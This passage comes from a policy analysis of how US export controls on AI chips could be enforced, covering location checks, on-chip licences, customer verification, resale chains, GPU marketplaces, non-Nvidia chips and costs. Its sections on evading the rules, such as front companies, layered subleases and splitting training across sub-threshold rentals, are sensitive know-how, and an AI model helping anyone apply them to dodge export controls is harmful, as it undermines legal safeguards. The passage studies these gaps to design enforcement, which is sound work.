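These cases involve different kinds of evasion, and no method covers all of them. The table assumes that the hardware checks are already in use and that smugglers have not broken them:

| Situation | Location check | On-chip licence | Customer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold and moved to China | Detects a late or missing reply, usually after delivery | Stops the chip if the authority refuses renewal | The seller may spot a front company before the sale |
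| Chips sold and used in place by a barred owner | Passes | Works normally unless the authority learns who the owner is | The seller may find the beneficial owner |
| Chips rented directly to a Chinese company | Passes | Works normally while the operator has a licence | The provider can identify the tenant before work starts |
| Chips inside the United States | Possible, but the Chip Security Act would not require it | Possible, but only if domestic chips have the lock | Sellers and providers can check, but the November rule does not cover renting there |
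| Chips kept offline | Shows only a missing reply | Stops the chip when its allowance runs out, unless someone delivers a new licence | Works for rentals, because the provider keeps its own records |
| Older chips without the feature | No coverage | No coverage | Works regardless of the chip's age |

The second row covers a company with a hidden Chinese parent that buys chips for its own data center in Malaysia. Neither the location check nor the cloud provider's check would catch this case, because the chips stay in place and no tenant signs a contract. The seller has to identify the beneficial owner. If it fails, later checks of the hardware will find nothing wrong.

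Many smuggled chips are older models. Epoch AI estimates that about 169,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, of which about 83% were from the Hopper generation and much of the rest were older A100s. It estimates that about 280,000 were smuggled in 2025, roughly half of them Blackwells. Together, these estimates suggest that only about three in ten of the chips smuggled over the two years were Blackwells, although they supplied around half of the computing power.

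Nvidia's current service can prove a chip's identity only on Blackwell and later generations. Even if the service had been running since 2024 and every smuggled chip had been registered, about 70% of those chips could not have sent the signed reply needed to prove their identity.

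## What happens when rented computing is resold?

A cloud provider can check its customers regardless of how old its chips are, but it normally checks only the company that signs the contract. If that company resells the computing power, the provider may have complete and accurate records on the company without knowing who is using the chips.

### Who resells computing power

Most resale is ordinary business. A cloud reseller buys capacity from a provider and sells it under its own name, often adding technical support or local billing. Its customers may never deal with the company that runs the data center.

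A sublease often starts when a customer has reserved more computing than it needs. An AI developer might rent a cluster for a year, finish training in seven months and let another company use it for the other five. Brokers match buyers with providers for a fee. The provider knows its customer if the two sign a contract with each other, but a broker that signs separate contracts with the provider and the buyer is a reseller.

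Intermediaries currently have plenty of capacity to choose from. Since the November rule took effect, thousands of Nvidia's B300s have gone on sale, many of them originally meant for data centers serving Chinese firms, according to *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). The price of renting a B300 has fallen about 7% in a month. An operator with unrented chips has less reason to turn away a Singapore firm whose paperwork is in order but which is vague about its own customers.

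Marketplaces list GPUs that belong to other people. On Vast.ai, GPU owners verify their identity, sign an agreement, install Vast.ai's software and set a price, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*, the company's page for owners. Vast.ai says it has "hundreds of hosts". A competitor, GPUnex, has more than 2,400 GPUs in over 150 data centers and verifies the business behind each supplier, according to a TechBullion article that reads like an advertisement for GPUnex.

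Those checks on suppliers protect customers from fraudulent hosts, but export controls depend on checking the customers. Peer-to-peer networks that take cryptocurrency may not check customers at all. GPUFlow, a vendor in this market, says many of these networks let people rent with only a wallet address, the equivalent of an account number.

### What each company in the chain knows

In the Malaysian example, the company that knows most about the tenant has no chips or data center of its own:

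| Company | What it knows from its own dealings | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| US server maker | The operator's identity and the chips' serial numbers | Who the operator's customers are |
| Malaysian operator | The Singapore firm's papers and payments, and how hard the chips are working | Who the Singapore firm's customers are |
| Singapore firm | The Chinese-owned company's contract, payments and logins | Who ultimately owns that company, if it uses a front |
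| Chinese-owned company | What it is computing | Whether the chips are the model it paid for, and where they are |

Only the Singapore firm deals with the real tenant. It may also have the least to lose, since it could be a shell company set up for this one contract.

Checking who owns the Singapore firm would not reveal the sublease, because the tenant is the firm's client and need not own any shares in it. An operator that checked only ownership, which BIS singles out in its November rule, could correctly clear the Singapore firm and still end up serving a Chinese company.

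The chips' activity may indicate how many customers are using them. A reseller with 50 small customers should produce many unrelated patterns of activity. If all 4,000 chips start, pause and exchange data together, one user probably has the whole cluster. The Singapore firm could claim to be that user, but the operator could ask to meet the engineers who are training the model.

### Passing the duty down the chain

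The operator could use a flow-down clause, which would require the Singapore firm to verify its customers, disclose their names and put the same terms in every contract with them. Each extra reseller makes it more likely that the tenant's name will be lost. If each of three sellers has a 90% chance of obtaining the right name and passing it on, the name reaches the top of the chain 73% of the time (0.9³).

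Chip sellers are already trying to control whom their customers serve. Nvidia told data-center partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026). After the November rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia chips told neoclouds that they would not supply GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese companies, according to two people familiar with the matter who spoke to CNBC.

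Nvidia's cap was much looser than the new rule. 49% of the Malaysian operator's 4,000 H200s would be 1,960 chips, or more than two and a half times the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. A complete ban is stricter, and it is simpler because nobody has to count chips. But the Singapore firm is a non-Chinese customer, so its order would satisfy both conditions unless they also applied to the firm's own customers.

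Nvidia now also requires neoclouds to list their customers and how much capacity each one needs before it allocates any chips, according to a report in The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*. Nvidia declined to comment and has not published the requirements. Neoclouds have a strong reason to comply, because demand for the chips exceeds supply. But the Malaysian operator could truthfully submit a list naming only the Singapore firm. A list drawn up before delivery would also miss any sublease arranged later.

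The US government can attach similar conditions to export licences. For H200-class chips going to China, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires the recipient to have rigorous know-your-customer procedures that prevent unauthorized remote access. The applicant must also list remote users who are in China or seven other places, or whose ultimate parent company has its headquarters in one of them. BIS could ask for the same from applicants for the new Malaysian licence. Prosecutors could then use the written application as evidence of a false statement if a company left out a tenant it knew about.

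Contract terms bind only the companies that sign them. The Malaysian operator has no contract with the Chinese-owned company, and suing a shell company in Singapore might recover nothing.

### How the two US rules treat resellers

The Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal would have allowed US cloud providers to work only with foreign resellers whose customer-identification programs met the same standard as their own, according to a summary on the legal news site JD Supra. If BIS asked for a copy of a reseller's program, the provider would have had ten days to supply it.

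Under the proposal, providers would have had to verify an American customer's identity only if the account gained a foreign beneficial owner or the customer resold some of the capacity to a foreigner. To reduce the burden on US resellers, Commerce would have let them adopt their provider's verification program instead of writing their own. The proposal did not count the foreign subsidiaries of US cloud companies as US providers, so a cloud company's duties could have depended on which of its entities signed the contract.

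A reseller may not do what it promised in its written program. Findley and colleagues posed as customers to find out how company-formation firms behaved, and BIS could test cloud resellers the same way.

The November 2026 rule's wording on indirect access covers resale. The rule applies to computing power that a data center provides "to or for" a Chinese-owned company. The word "for" seems broad enough to include a Singapore firm that trains a model itself and gives the finished model to a Chinese client that never logs in to the chips.

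The Singapore firm could be required to get a licence, as an "other party making the transfer", though it never possessed the chips. The operator might not know that a licence was necessary, and the Singapore firm might know but have strong reasons not to say so.

The 2024 proposal stated more clearly what a provider had to do about a reseller. In its summary of the November rule, BIS calls for "robust due diligence" on customers but doesn't specify how far down a chain of resellers the operator must look.

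### Limits, liability and audits

An operator could forbid customers from reselling more than a certain amount of computing without permission, or BIS could make this a condition of a licence. A limit of 757 H200s would match the November threshold and still let a developer sublet a few spare servers. The limit would have to apply to a customer's total resales. Otherwise, the Singapore firm could split its 4,000 chips into eight contracts of 500, all with companies controlled by the same Chinese parent.

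A resale limit is also easy to break, since a customer may only need to share a password to give someone else access. An operator that was liable for unlawful resale would have a reason to look for it. Deliberate ignorance is already no defence under US export rules, but if the Singapore firm deceived the operator with convincing documents, the operator may lack "knowledge" of the resale.

A stricter law could hold the operator responsible for whoever used its chips, regardless of what it knew. The operator might then demand a large deposit from the Singapore firm, inspect its records or refuse to deal with resellers. Small resellers would probably suffer most. The law would also be harsh on an operator that was told a lie it could not have detected. A fairer version would excuse operators that collected the end users' names and compared them with their own usage data.

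For that to work, providers would need to report which customers resell capacity and how much. An auditor could then extend Avellar and Grunewald's comparison of computing supplied with hours billed to the next company in the chain. The Singapore firm bought 8.64 million chip-hours from the operator. If it reported using 2 million itself and selling 5 million to named customers, it would still have to explain the other 1.64 million.

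The auditor could also ask those customers to confirm their purchases. The Singapore firm would then need false customers with matching records to hide the Chinese-owned company. This check would be weakest for the 2 million hours that the firm said it had used itself, because no other company could confirm them. As with Megaspeed, the auditor would have to come from outside.

### What checks on the chips can add

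A location check could help an auditor establish how much computing capacity the operator and its resellers had to account for, but it cannot identify the tenant.

Some checks protect tenants from resellers. The Chinese-owned company could use the topology certificate from Alpay and Alpay to check that it was getting the H200s it had paid for and that nobody had moved its work to another machine. This is useful on marketplaces because tenants cannot access the manufacturer's own attestation on many rented GPUs. But the tenant runs the test to learn about the seller, so the government does not learn what it wants to know about the tenant.

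An investigator could also use attestation to trace a chain from the customer's end, by renting a few GPUs from a reseller and having the chips sign a challenge. If BIS had a chip registry, it could use the signatures to identify the operator that owned the chips, even if the reseller kept its supplier secret. BIS could then ask that operator how much other computing it had supplied to the reseller. The investigator would still not know who the reseller's other customers were.

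### How much can a marketplace supply?

By GPUnex's figures, the average data center has 16 GPUs, or two eight-chip servers. If they were all H200s, the average site would provide about 2% of the November threshold. All 2,400 GPUs together would provide 38 million TPP, more than three times the threshold, but they would be spread across more than 150 sites.

Even these figures overstate what one customer could rent at once, because some of the GPUs are presumably busy. They also don't show how many GPUs share a fast network. Vast.ai's figure is a number of hosts, so it is even less useful for estimating the size of its largest cluster. Vast.ai also lets hosts offer interruptible rentals, which are poorly suited to long training runs. The published figures therefore give no evidence that either marketplace could supply 758 well-connected H200s at once, though they don't rule it out.

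Only a small group of companies provides much larger clusters. SemiAnalysis, in one edition of its ClusterMAX ratings of GPU clouds, named CoreWeave as the only provider outside the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) experienced in reliably running clusters of more than 10,000 H100s. Other providers may have gained that experience since. Still, a developer that wanted to hide a very large training run would do better to sublease part of a big provider's cluster than to search the marketplaces.

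### Can small rentals add up to a large training run?

Six rentals of 757 H200s, each just below the threshold, would together provide 4,542 chips. The connection between the sites would make it difficult to train a model on them.

Take a model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In each step of ordinary training, every site works out a correction to all the parameters, and the sites then combine their corrections. At two bytes per parameter, each site has to send 200 gigabytes, or 1,600 gigabits. Over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, this takes:

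1,600 ÷ 10 = 160 seconds

The computing itself takes far less time. A common rule of thumb is that training needs six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word). If the model reads 4 million tokens in each step, and the chips reach the 34% utilisation assumed earlier, the step takes:

(6 × 10¹¹ × 4 × 10⁶) ÷ (4,542 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.34) ≈ 1.6 seconds

The chips would therefore spend about 99% of their time waiting for data.

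Developers can avoid most of this delay by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before combining the results. If the six sites combined their results every 500 steps, they would compute for about 13 minutes and then exchange data for less than three, so the chips would be working 83% of the time. The copies diverge between exchanges, which can make the final model worse than one trained with the same computing power in a single cluster. Developers have trained working language models over the internet this way, but they were much smaller than frontier models.

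At 83%, the six rentals could perform about 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, which is nearly as many as the Malaysian cluster and enough for serious training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in the same time would take about 60 such rentals, with about 46,000 H200s in total, and would be much harder to arrange without attracting attention. Marketplaces are less suitable still, because the tenant would need 284 sites with 16 chips each to get even 4,542 chips, and GPUnex has only a little over half that many sites.

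The six data centers might also count as "linked" under the November rule, since the links can be digital, as Morrison Foerster notes. Together they would provide 72 million TPP, six times the threshold. But the tenant's software would create the link, and each operator would see only its own 757 chips.

An operator could notice the data exchanges, because few businesses send 200 gigabytes out of a data center every 16 minutes. The tenant could hide them better by exchanging data less often or compressing it more, though either might make the model worse.

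Running a finished model doesn't require such exchanges, and neither does much of the work in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Separate servers can generate the attempts and send back only the results. Egan and Heim designed their customer checks for training and excluded running models, so their threshold would not address that use.

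BIS wants to control where Chinese companies run advanced models, and even small marketplaces matter for that purpose. One server with eight H200s can run many large models. If all of GPUnex's chips were H200s, they would fill 300 such servers.

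## What about chips whose designers do not take part?

A cloud provider can check its customers no matter who designed its chips. Location checks and on-chip licences are less flexible, because they usually need firmware that only the designer can sign. Most of the work on them so far concerns Nvidia's chips, but Nvidia does not supply the whole market. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of AI chip sales, gives the computing power that five designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025:

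| Designer | H100-equivalents shipped | Share of the five |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960,000 | 65.5% |
| Google | 976,000 | 21.6% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5.0% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 4.9% |
| Huawei | 132,000 | 2.9% |

AMD, like Nvidia, sells chips to outside customers, so similar checks could work for both. Google and Amazon design chips mainly for their own data centers. Huawei is a Chinese company under US sanctions and has no reason to help enforce US export controls.

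### Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta

At the end of 2025, Google held computing power equal to about 5 million H100s, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from its TPUs (confidence interval 3.1–4.5 million), so they provided about a fifth of the world's AI computing power.

Amazon has disclosed that it deployed 1.4 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI puts each at about two-thirds the speed of an H100, so together they amount to roughly 0.9 million H100-equivalents, or between 4% and 5% of the world total. Microsoft and Meta also have in-house designs, called Maia and MTIA, according to The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide to the industry. Epoch AI's sales data cover neither chip, so their share is unclear.

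Until 2026, outsiders could use TPUs and Trainium only by renting them. A location check adds little under that arrangement, because Google owns its TPUs, runs the building they are in and already tracks where they are, and no distributor or reseller handles them on the way. The remaining risk is a customer who should not have access, which customer checks are meant to catch.

This arrangement is weak because one company holds nearly all the evidence. An auditor investigating Nvidia chips can compare the records of the designer, the server builder and the operator. Google both designs and operates its TPUs, and often uses them as well. The auditor would have one outside source, Broadcom, the chip company that handles the TPUs' physical design, orders them from TSMC and sells them to Google. The auditor could use Broadcom's delivery records to confirm how many TPUs Google has, but not who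 rents them.

Nvidia offers the public a way to get a signed proof of identity from an individual recent GPU. None of the four companies appears to offer this for its custom chips, though the chips may still contain suitable keys. Petrie worked out a licensing scheme for the H100 from Nvidia's published descriptions, but an outsider would struggle to do the same for a TPU.

### Custom chips in other people's buildings

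Google delivered TPUs to customers' own data centers for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, Ghoshal reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (2026). Google did not name the buyers, and it still keeps most of its TPUs to use or rent out. Haranas's *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (2026) reported that by October, Google had more than 100 significant TPU customers, including those who rent, and had agreed to supply TPU systems through Oracle and the infrastructure company Crux AI. Oracle will start deploying TPUs in 2027 and will be the first large cloud company besides Google to offer them, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *谷歌，盘后暴跌* (2026).

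Amazon plans to sell its Trainium chips directly to customers from late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon is already testing the chips in data centers it does not operate. In June, Amazon's head of chip development, Peter DeSantis, pointed to growing demand outside the United States for computing that customers manage locally, according to the Russian trade site ServerNews' *Amazon начала переговоры о продаже своих ИИ-ускорителей Trainium сторонним ЦОД* (2026).

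Customers who want to manage their own computing will also manage their own tenants. Once Amazon sells a Trainium system to a Malaysian operator, Amazon knows no more about the operator's tenants than the US server maker in the running example does.

These chips should be harder to smuggle in small numbers. Google sells a TPU "system" that combines the chips with its own software, compilers and optical networking, and Amazon also plans to start by selling complete systems. Eight TPUs without the rest of the system would probably be less useful to a smuggler than a standard eight-GPU Nvidia server. But a buyer that keeps the whole system in place can rent it to others as easily as any other system.

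The Chip Security Act would apply to these exports if the chips exceed the usual performance thresholds. Google could comply for TPUs in its own foreign data centers by certifying that it controls and operates them. It could hardly certify that for a system a customer runs, so either the customer would need on-site audits or Google would have to supply firmware for location checks. Google may also ship many systems before the first requirement takes effect, and those would mostly escape it.

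The Act's exemption for chip manufacturers would protect TSMC. Broadcom's position is less clear, because Huizenga's amendment exempts a company that fabricates chips only if it does not also design them, and Broadcom does part of the design.

### What Huawei and Cambricon can supply

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. Cambricon, a Beijing company that started within the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is a much smaller supplier. The table shows Epoch AI's estimates of their sales in 2025. The TPP figures for the two Ascends follow from their commonly quoted 16-bit speeds, and Cambricon's comes from an analyst report that Epoch AI cites:

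| Chip | Sold in 2025 | TPP per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B | about 200,000 | 5,120 | 70,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 600,000 | 12,800 | 460,000 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590 | about 110,000 | 4,493 | 29,000 |

For comparison, an H100 has a TPP of 15,832. Huawei produced the equivalent of about 530,000 H100s in 2025 (90% range 450,000–620,000). Nvidia shipped more than five times that in the last quarter alone.

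The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 output at only 200,000 Ascend chips, a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. Epoch AI suggests that the department may have counted only chips made entirely within China. Huawei had relied on TSMC for the main part of the chip and on imported memory until the United States tightened export controls. If that explains the difference, the lower number is a better guide to how many chips Huawei can make without foreign parts.

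Sales have grown since then. Huawei expected about $12 billion in chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Chip Revenue Surges Despite American Export Controls* (2026). If the price of computing power stayed the same, the 2026 revenue would correspond to about 850,000 H100-equivalents. Cambricon aimed to produce 500,000 chips in 2026. If they all ran at the speed of the Siyuan 590, they would add 130,000 H100-equivalents, but some would be the faster Siyuan 690 and others would be less advanced chips.

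Peak speed overstates how well these chips perform in practice. The 910C reaches an estimated 60–70% of the H100's performance when running language models, and about a seventh of the speed of Nvidia's B300 on 4-bit numbers, according to Hart's *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift* (2026). Developers increasingly use such short numbers to run models cheaply, so the 910C trails Nvidia's current chips by much more than it trails the H100.

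The training version of Huawei's Ascend 960 chip is due in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters earlier than planned, the Russian publisher Открытые системы reported in *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026). According to the same report, Huawei says each 960 will be about twice as good as its predecessor. Huawei's exports still seem to be at an early stage. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) describes the company as exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt.

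### How far US law reaches

The US government cannot make Huawei sign firmware for a location check or an on-chip licence. In principle, somebody else could add a guarantee processor beside one of Huawei's Ascend chips, but only with the owner's consent. A location check would be of little use anyway, because it is meant to detect whether a chip has gone to China, and Huawei's chips come from there.

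A cloud provider can check its customers whatever chips it uses, but its government decides who sees the results. Chinese cloud companies check identities under Chinese law, which has required real names for many online services since 2017. A Chinese provider might know who is renting its Ascend chips, but the United States would have no right to that information.

The June amendment to the Chip Security Act widens the kinds of chip that Commerce can regulate, but does not give it authority over every chip in the world. It covers chips in the existing export-control categories and "other functionally equivalent or substantially similar items", and the 910C is functionally similar to an H100 by any ordinary reading. But the amendment takes its definitions of re-export and transfer from the Export Control Reform Act, where both apply only to items already subject to US controls. The "similar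 items" clause is more useful for American custom chips, because a designer could not escape the rules by giving its product an unusual architecture.

US controls can apply to a foreign chip if its maker used American technology, software or equipment. BIS relied on this in its May 2025 guidance on Chinese AI chips, which said that Huawei had probably developed or produced the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D in violation of US export rules, so companies that used them without authorization risked breaking the rules too. BIS had first announced that using Ascends "anywhere in the world" was a violation, then replaced this with a warning that it could be one.

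The guidance gives a Malaysian operator that also buys Nvidia chips a good reason to avoid Ascends, because BIS could cut off its American supply. An operator that uses only Chinese chips has less to lose. If Commerce applied the Act to Ascends abroad, an operator willing to admit auditors could comply without Huawei's help, since on-site audits count as a chip security mechanism.

The amendment also covers the possibility that foreign chips undercut American ones. Commerce would have to assess foreign competitors every year, and it could waive any of the Act's requirements after consulting the State, Defense and Energy departments. To do so, it would have to find that the mechanisms place an undue burden on US competitiveness and conflict with national security, and that its other export-control powers had not dealt with a "sufficient volume" of foreign chips outside the Act.

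Congress would get at least 30 days' notice, with a detailed quantitative analysis. The amendment does not define "sufficient volume". Huawei's share of the computing power shipped in late 2025, about 3%, would be weak grounds for a worldwide waiver. Commerce might have a stronger case if it looked only at countries where Huawei was winning contracts.

### Would tracking drive buyers to Huawei?

Opponents of the Act fear that tracking would drive foreign buyers to Huawei. That would undermine the Trump administration's aim of having other countries rely on American AI infrastructure. To switch, a buyer would have to dislike tracking enough to accept slower chips and adapt its software to them. The buyer would also have to trust Huawei's firmware more than Nvidia's, and Huawei would need chips to spare.

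China provides the clearest evidence that buyers can switch. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia in 2025 as China's main source of AI computing power, measured by rated speed and excluding smuggled chips. Huawei's Eric Xu says its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's there, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Cambricon's sales of the Siyuan 590 rose from about 25,000 in 2024 to 110,000 in 2025, even though the average price rose 26%. Revenue at Biren, another Chinese designer, grew almost twentyfold in the year to mid-2026, according to Hart.

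But those buyers had lost access to the American chips they wanted. Epoch AI attributes Huawei's lead to the pause in official Nvidia exports after the United States tightened controls on the H20, a slower chip that Nvidia made for China. A Malaysian company that has to accept location checks can still buy a B200. The Chinese figures reflect the effects of a ban, so they are poor evidence about tracking.

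Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence requirement for foreign neoclouds is a better test, but it is less than a week old. If many of these companies switch to Huawei over the next year, the opponents' argument will look much stronger. Some might instead choose American chips whose designers don't require tracking. A law covering every US designer would remove that option, and with it the commercial disadvantage of cooperating first.

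Huawei could already supply an individual buyer. To match the TPP of 4,000 H200s, the Malaysian operator would need 4,948 Ascend 910Cs. If each 910C performed only 60–70% as well as an H100, the operator would need about 5,700 to 6,700, plus the power and space to run them. That many chips would be roughly 1% of the 910Cs that Huawei sold in 2025, and Huawei or the Chinese government might well set some aside for a customer of strategic value.

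A general shift is much less plausible. According to Epoch AI, five US companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. They are unlikely to replace it with Huawei's Ascends. Chinese companies owned about 5%. The remaining 24% or so is equivalent to about 4.8 million H100s, some of which belongs to American companies such as xAI. Replacing a tenth of it would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, almost everything that Huawei sold in 2025.

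Huawei also has customers waiting at home. When it presented its new plans in September 2026, it admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie reported in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (2026). Until supply catches up, each Ascend chip it exports would take a sale from the United States but also leave Chinese developers with less computing power.

Nvidia, by contrast, has had more orders than it can fill, so other customers would probably take any chips a reluctant buyer turned down. The B300s that the November rule has put on the market complicate this, but cheaper American chips give buyers even less reason to switch to Ascends.

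The argument could become stronger with time. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies dominating chipmaking, and that this dominance may end before the stronger mechanisms are ready. It is unlikely to end soon. If Nvidia kept shipping at its late-2025 rate and Huawei doubled its output every year from 850,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, Huawei would need almost four years to catch up. But it could win over some countries well before then, particularly if it offered finished data centers and cheap loans.

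### Do customer checks carry the same risk?

Tenants can leave more easily than owners. A tenant that dislikes its provider's questions can switch to another when its contract ends, whereas a company that has bought 4,000 H200s has to use or sell them.

But the November rule covers American chips in almost any foreign data center, so a tenant that wants to avoid checks has to find either a careless operator or one with Chinese chips. A European company worried about privacy would gain little by moving to a Chinese cloud, which would also check its identity and might have to share what it learned with the Chinese government.

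For Chinese-owned tenants, however, the check can lead to a refusal. They are also the customers most likely to accept Ascends, since many already use them in China. A Malaysian operator that wanted to keep its Chinese tenants could rent them Ascends housed in a separate building, if Huawei would supply the chips and the operator was willing to risk its access to Nvidia's.

The rule on customers may help Huawei more than tracking would. A location check would inconvenience an honest operator without driving away tenants, whereas the November rule could make it lose every Chinese tenant above the threshold unless BIS grants a licence. The early disruption in Southeast Asia is consistent with this, but there is no clear sign yet that operators there are replacing American chips with Ascends.

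## What does each method cost, and how soon could it work?

Checking a chip's location through firmware is the cheapest chip-level method and the closest to regular use. Estimates of its cost range from under $1 million over several years to about $12.5 million a year, but they exclude follow-up work when a chip fails the check. Customer verification needs no new technology, so most of its cost is staff time.

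### Why the price of location checks went up

In 2024, Brass and Aarne of IAPS estimated that a location-checking system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. They assumed several dozen landmarks at most, using ordinary servers. Their "extremely tentative" figures were $1,500 to $3,000 to set up each server and $2,000 to $6,500 a year to run it. For 36 landmarks over three years, that comes to:

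lowest: 36 × ($1,500 + 3 × $2,000) = $270,000

highest: 36 × ($3,000 + 3 × $6,500) = $810,000

Both totals leave some money for firmware. But 48 landmarks at the higher prices would cost $1.7 million over five years, so staying within the $1 million limit depends on a small network, a short period or low prices.

Transformer reported a much higher IAPS estimate in 2025, with 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each:

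100 × $25,000 = $2.5 million a year

500 × $25,000 = $12.5 million a year

Avellar and Grunewald give the same cost range for the landmarks and add as much as $1 million for developing the firmware. In the 2024 paper, $1 million was the upper limit for the whole system.

The number of landmarks needed depends on what the regulator wants to know. Brass and Aarne wanted only to rule out barred countries, but placing a chip within about 100 km takes many more landmarks. The IAPS design document cites studies that used 80 landmarks in Europe and 450 in the United States, and it recommends adding more near the borders of restricted countries. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025) reports that fewer than 500 could give good accuracy worldwide, and that a network aimed at smuggling routes could be smaller and cheaper.

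Each landmark also costs roughly four to twelve times as much to run in the later estimate. Transformer doesn't break down the $25,000, but stronger security and better network connections might explain some of the increase, because Brass and Aarne's annual figure covers only data-center fees and maintenance. Renting servers could reduce the cost, and the demonstration on H100s used servers from Google's cloud.

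Even the largest network, at $12.5 million a year, would cost only $125 per GPU annually if divided among the 100,000 GPUs that Nvidia says its own service covers.

### Investigations, integration and lost sales

Somebody has to investigate the chips that fail a location check. *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, found delay-based checks feasible in a few exercises but warned of frequent false positives. In the earlier example, landmarks check 100,000 chips every hour, all of them where their owners say they are, and one reply in 1,000 arrives late. If two late replies in a row triggered an inquiry, there would be about 876 false alarms a year. If each inquiry took ten hours at $102.30 an hour, the rate the Commerce Department used for its own staff in 2024, the total cost would be about $900,000 a year.

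That annual total is nearly as much as the upper estimate for the one-time work of developing the firmware. Flagging a chip only if at least nine of its last 1,000 replies were late would reduce the false alarms to fewer than ten a year. Investigating a genuine case would take far longer than ten hours, since an investigator might have to trace a shell company that no longer exists.

Data-center operators would also have work to do, such as reconfiguring firewalls and reporting resales. If this took 40 hours per site, it would cost about $4,000 at the same hourly rate. That is about $1 per chip for the Malaysian operator, which has 4,000 chips, but more than $250 per chip for a small site with 16.

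Lost sales could cost far more than any of the engineering. Trade groups told Congress in 2025 that tracking requirements might "come at too great a cost", according to Transformer. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 GPUs for at least $4.6 billion, which suggests a price of about $34,000 per GPU, including other hardware. At that price, a lost order for 4,000 GPUs would be worth about $135 million, enough to run the largest landmark network for more than ten years.

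But losing a buyer doesn't necessarily reduce Nvidia's sales, because demand for its chips exceeds supply. AI Frontiers points out that location checks might even increase sales by making the US government more willing to approve exports to countries with a higher risk of smuggling.

### Licensing and sealed hardware

There seems to be no comparable price estimate for on-chip licensing. The firmware might not cost much more than a location check, but the authority would have to keep issuing licences for as long as the chips ran. If each licence lasted 18 days, a chip would need about 20 a year, and a fleet of 100,000 chips would need two million a year. Signing that many files is cheap, but deciding whether each owner still deserved a renewal would cost much more. The authority would therefore probably review owners once or twice a year and renew automatically in between.

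New hardware is expensive mainly because engineers have to design it, test it and try to break it. The added circuits would be small.

A sealed enclosure that disables the chip when someone tampers with it adds another cost, because a legitimate repair may sometimes trigger it. If enclosures wrongly disabled one chip in 1,000 each year, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 100 chips a year, worth about $3.4 million at Megaspeed's average price, which is more than the smaller landmark network would cost.

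### The paperwork of knowing a customer

The best official figures for customer verification come from the Commerce Department's January 2024 proposal for US cloud providers, which never took effect. Its notice in the Federal Register (2024) estimates the hours companies would spend on reporting and record-keeping. The last column below values those hours at the government's staff rate of $102.30 an hour, so the totals are only a rough guide to what companies would pay.

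| Task | Companies | Hours per company | Total hours | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up a customer-identification program | 897 | 274 | 245,000 | $25 million |
| Update and certify it each year | 929 | 91 | 84,000 | $8.6 million |
| Instruct foreign resellers and handle their reports | 692 | 184 | 127,000 | $13 million |

Setting up the programs and dealing with resellers would cost a combined $38 million or so, three times the annual cost of the largest landmark network. After that, the yearly update would cost about as much as a medium-sized landmark network. A single provider would spend about $28,000 to set up a program and $9,300 a year to maintain it, a noticeable expense for a small company but not for Amazon.

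Commerce estimated the government's own cost at $409,200. It assumed that two officials would each spend ten hours on each of 500 notifications, at $102.30 an hour. Those assumptions give a total of $1,023,000, two and a half times the estimate.

Banks' experience is a reason to treat such estimates with caution. In 2024, FinCEN proposed renewing the customer-identification rules for banks, brokers and other financial companies, and asked for comments on how much work they create (*Agency Information Collection Activities*). The American Bankers Association replied that FinCEN had dramatically underestimated how many accounts banks open each year, and therefore the work involved (ABA Banking Journal, 2024).

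Few cloud customers rent enough chips to cross the threshold in the November 2026 export rule, but providers would need to investigate each of those customers much more deeply than a bank investigates someone opening an account. The expense would be small relative to a large order. If the Malaysian operator spent $100,000 investigating the Singapore firm, that would add just over one cent to the cost of each of the 8.64 million chip-hours in the order. If the operator refused the firm, it would lose the whole contract.

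### What BIS would have to do

The Trump administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 fiscal year. Avellar and Grunewald say that even this would not fully make up for the agency's small budget and outdated technology. The largest landmark network would cost less than 3% of the requested amount, and BIS might not have to pay for it, because Avellar and Grunewald propose that chipmakers set it up.

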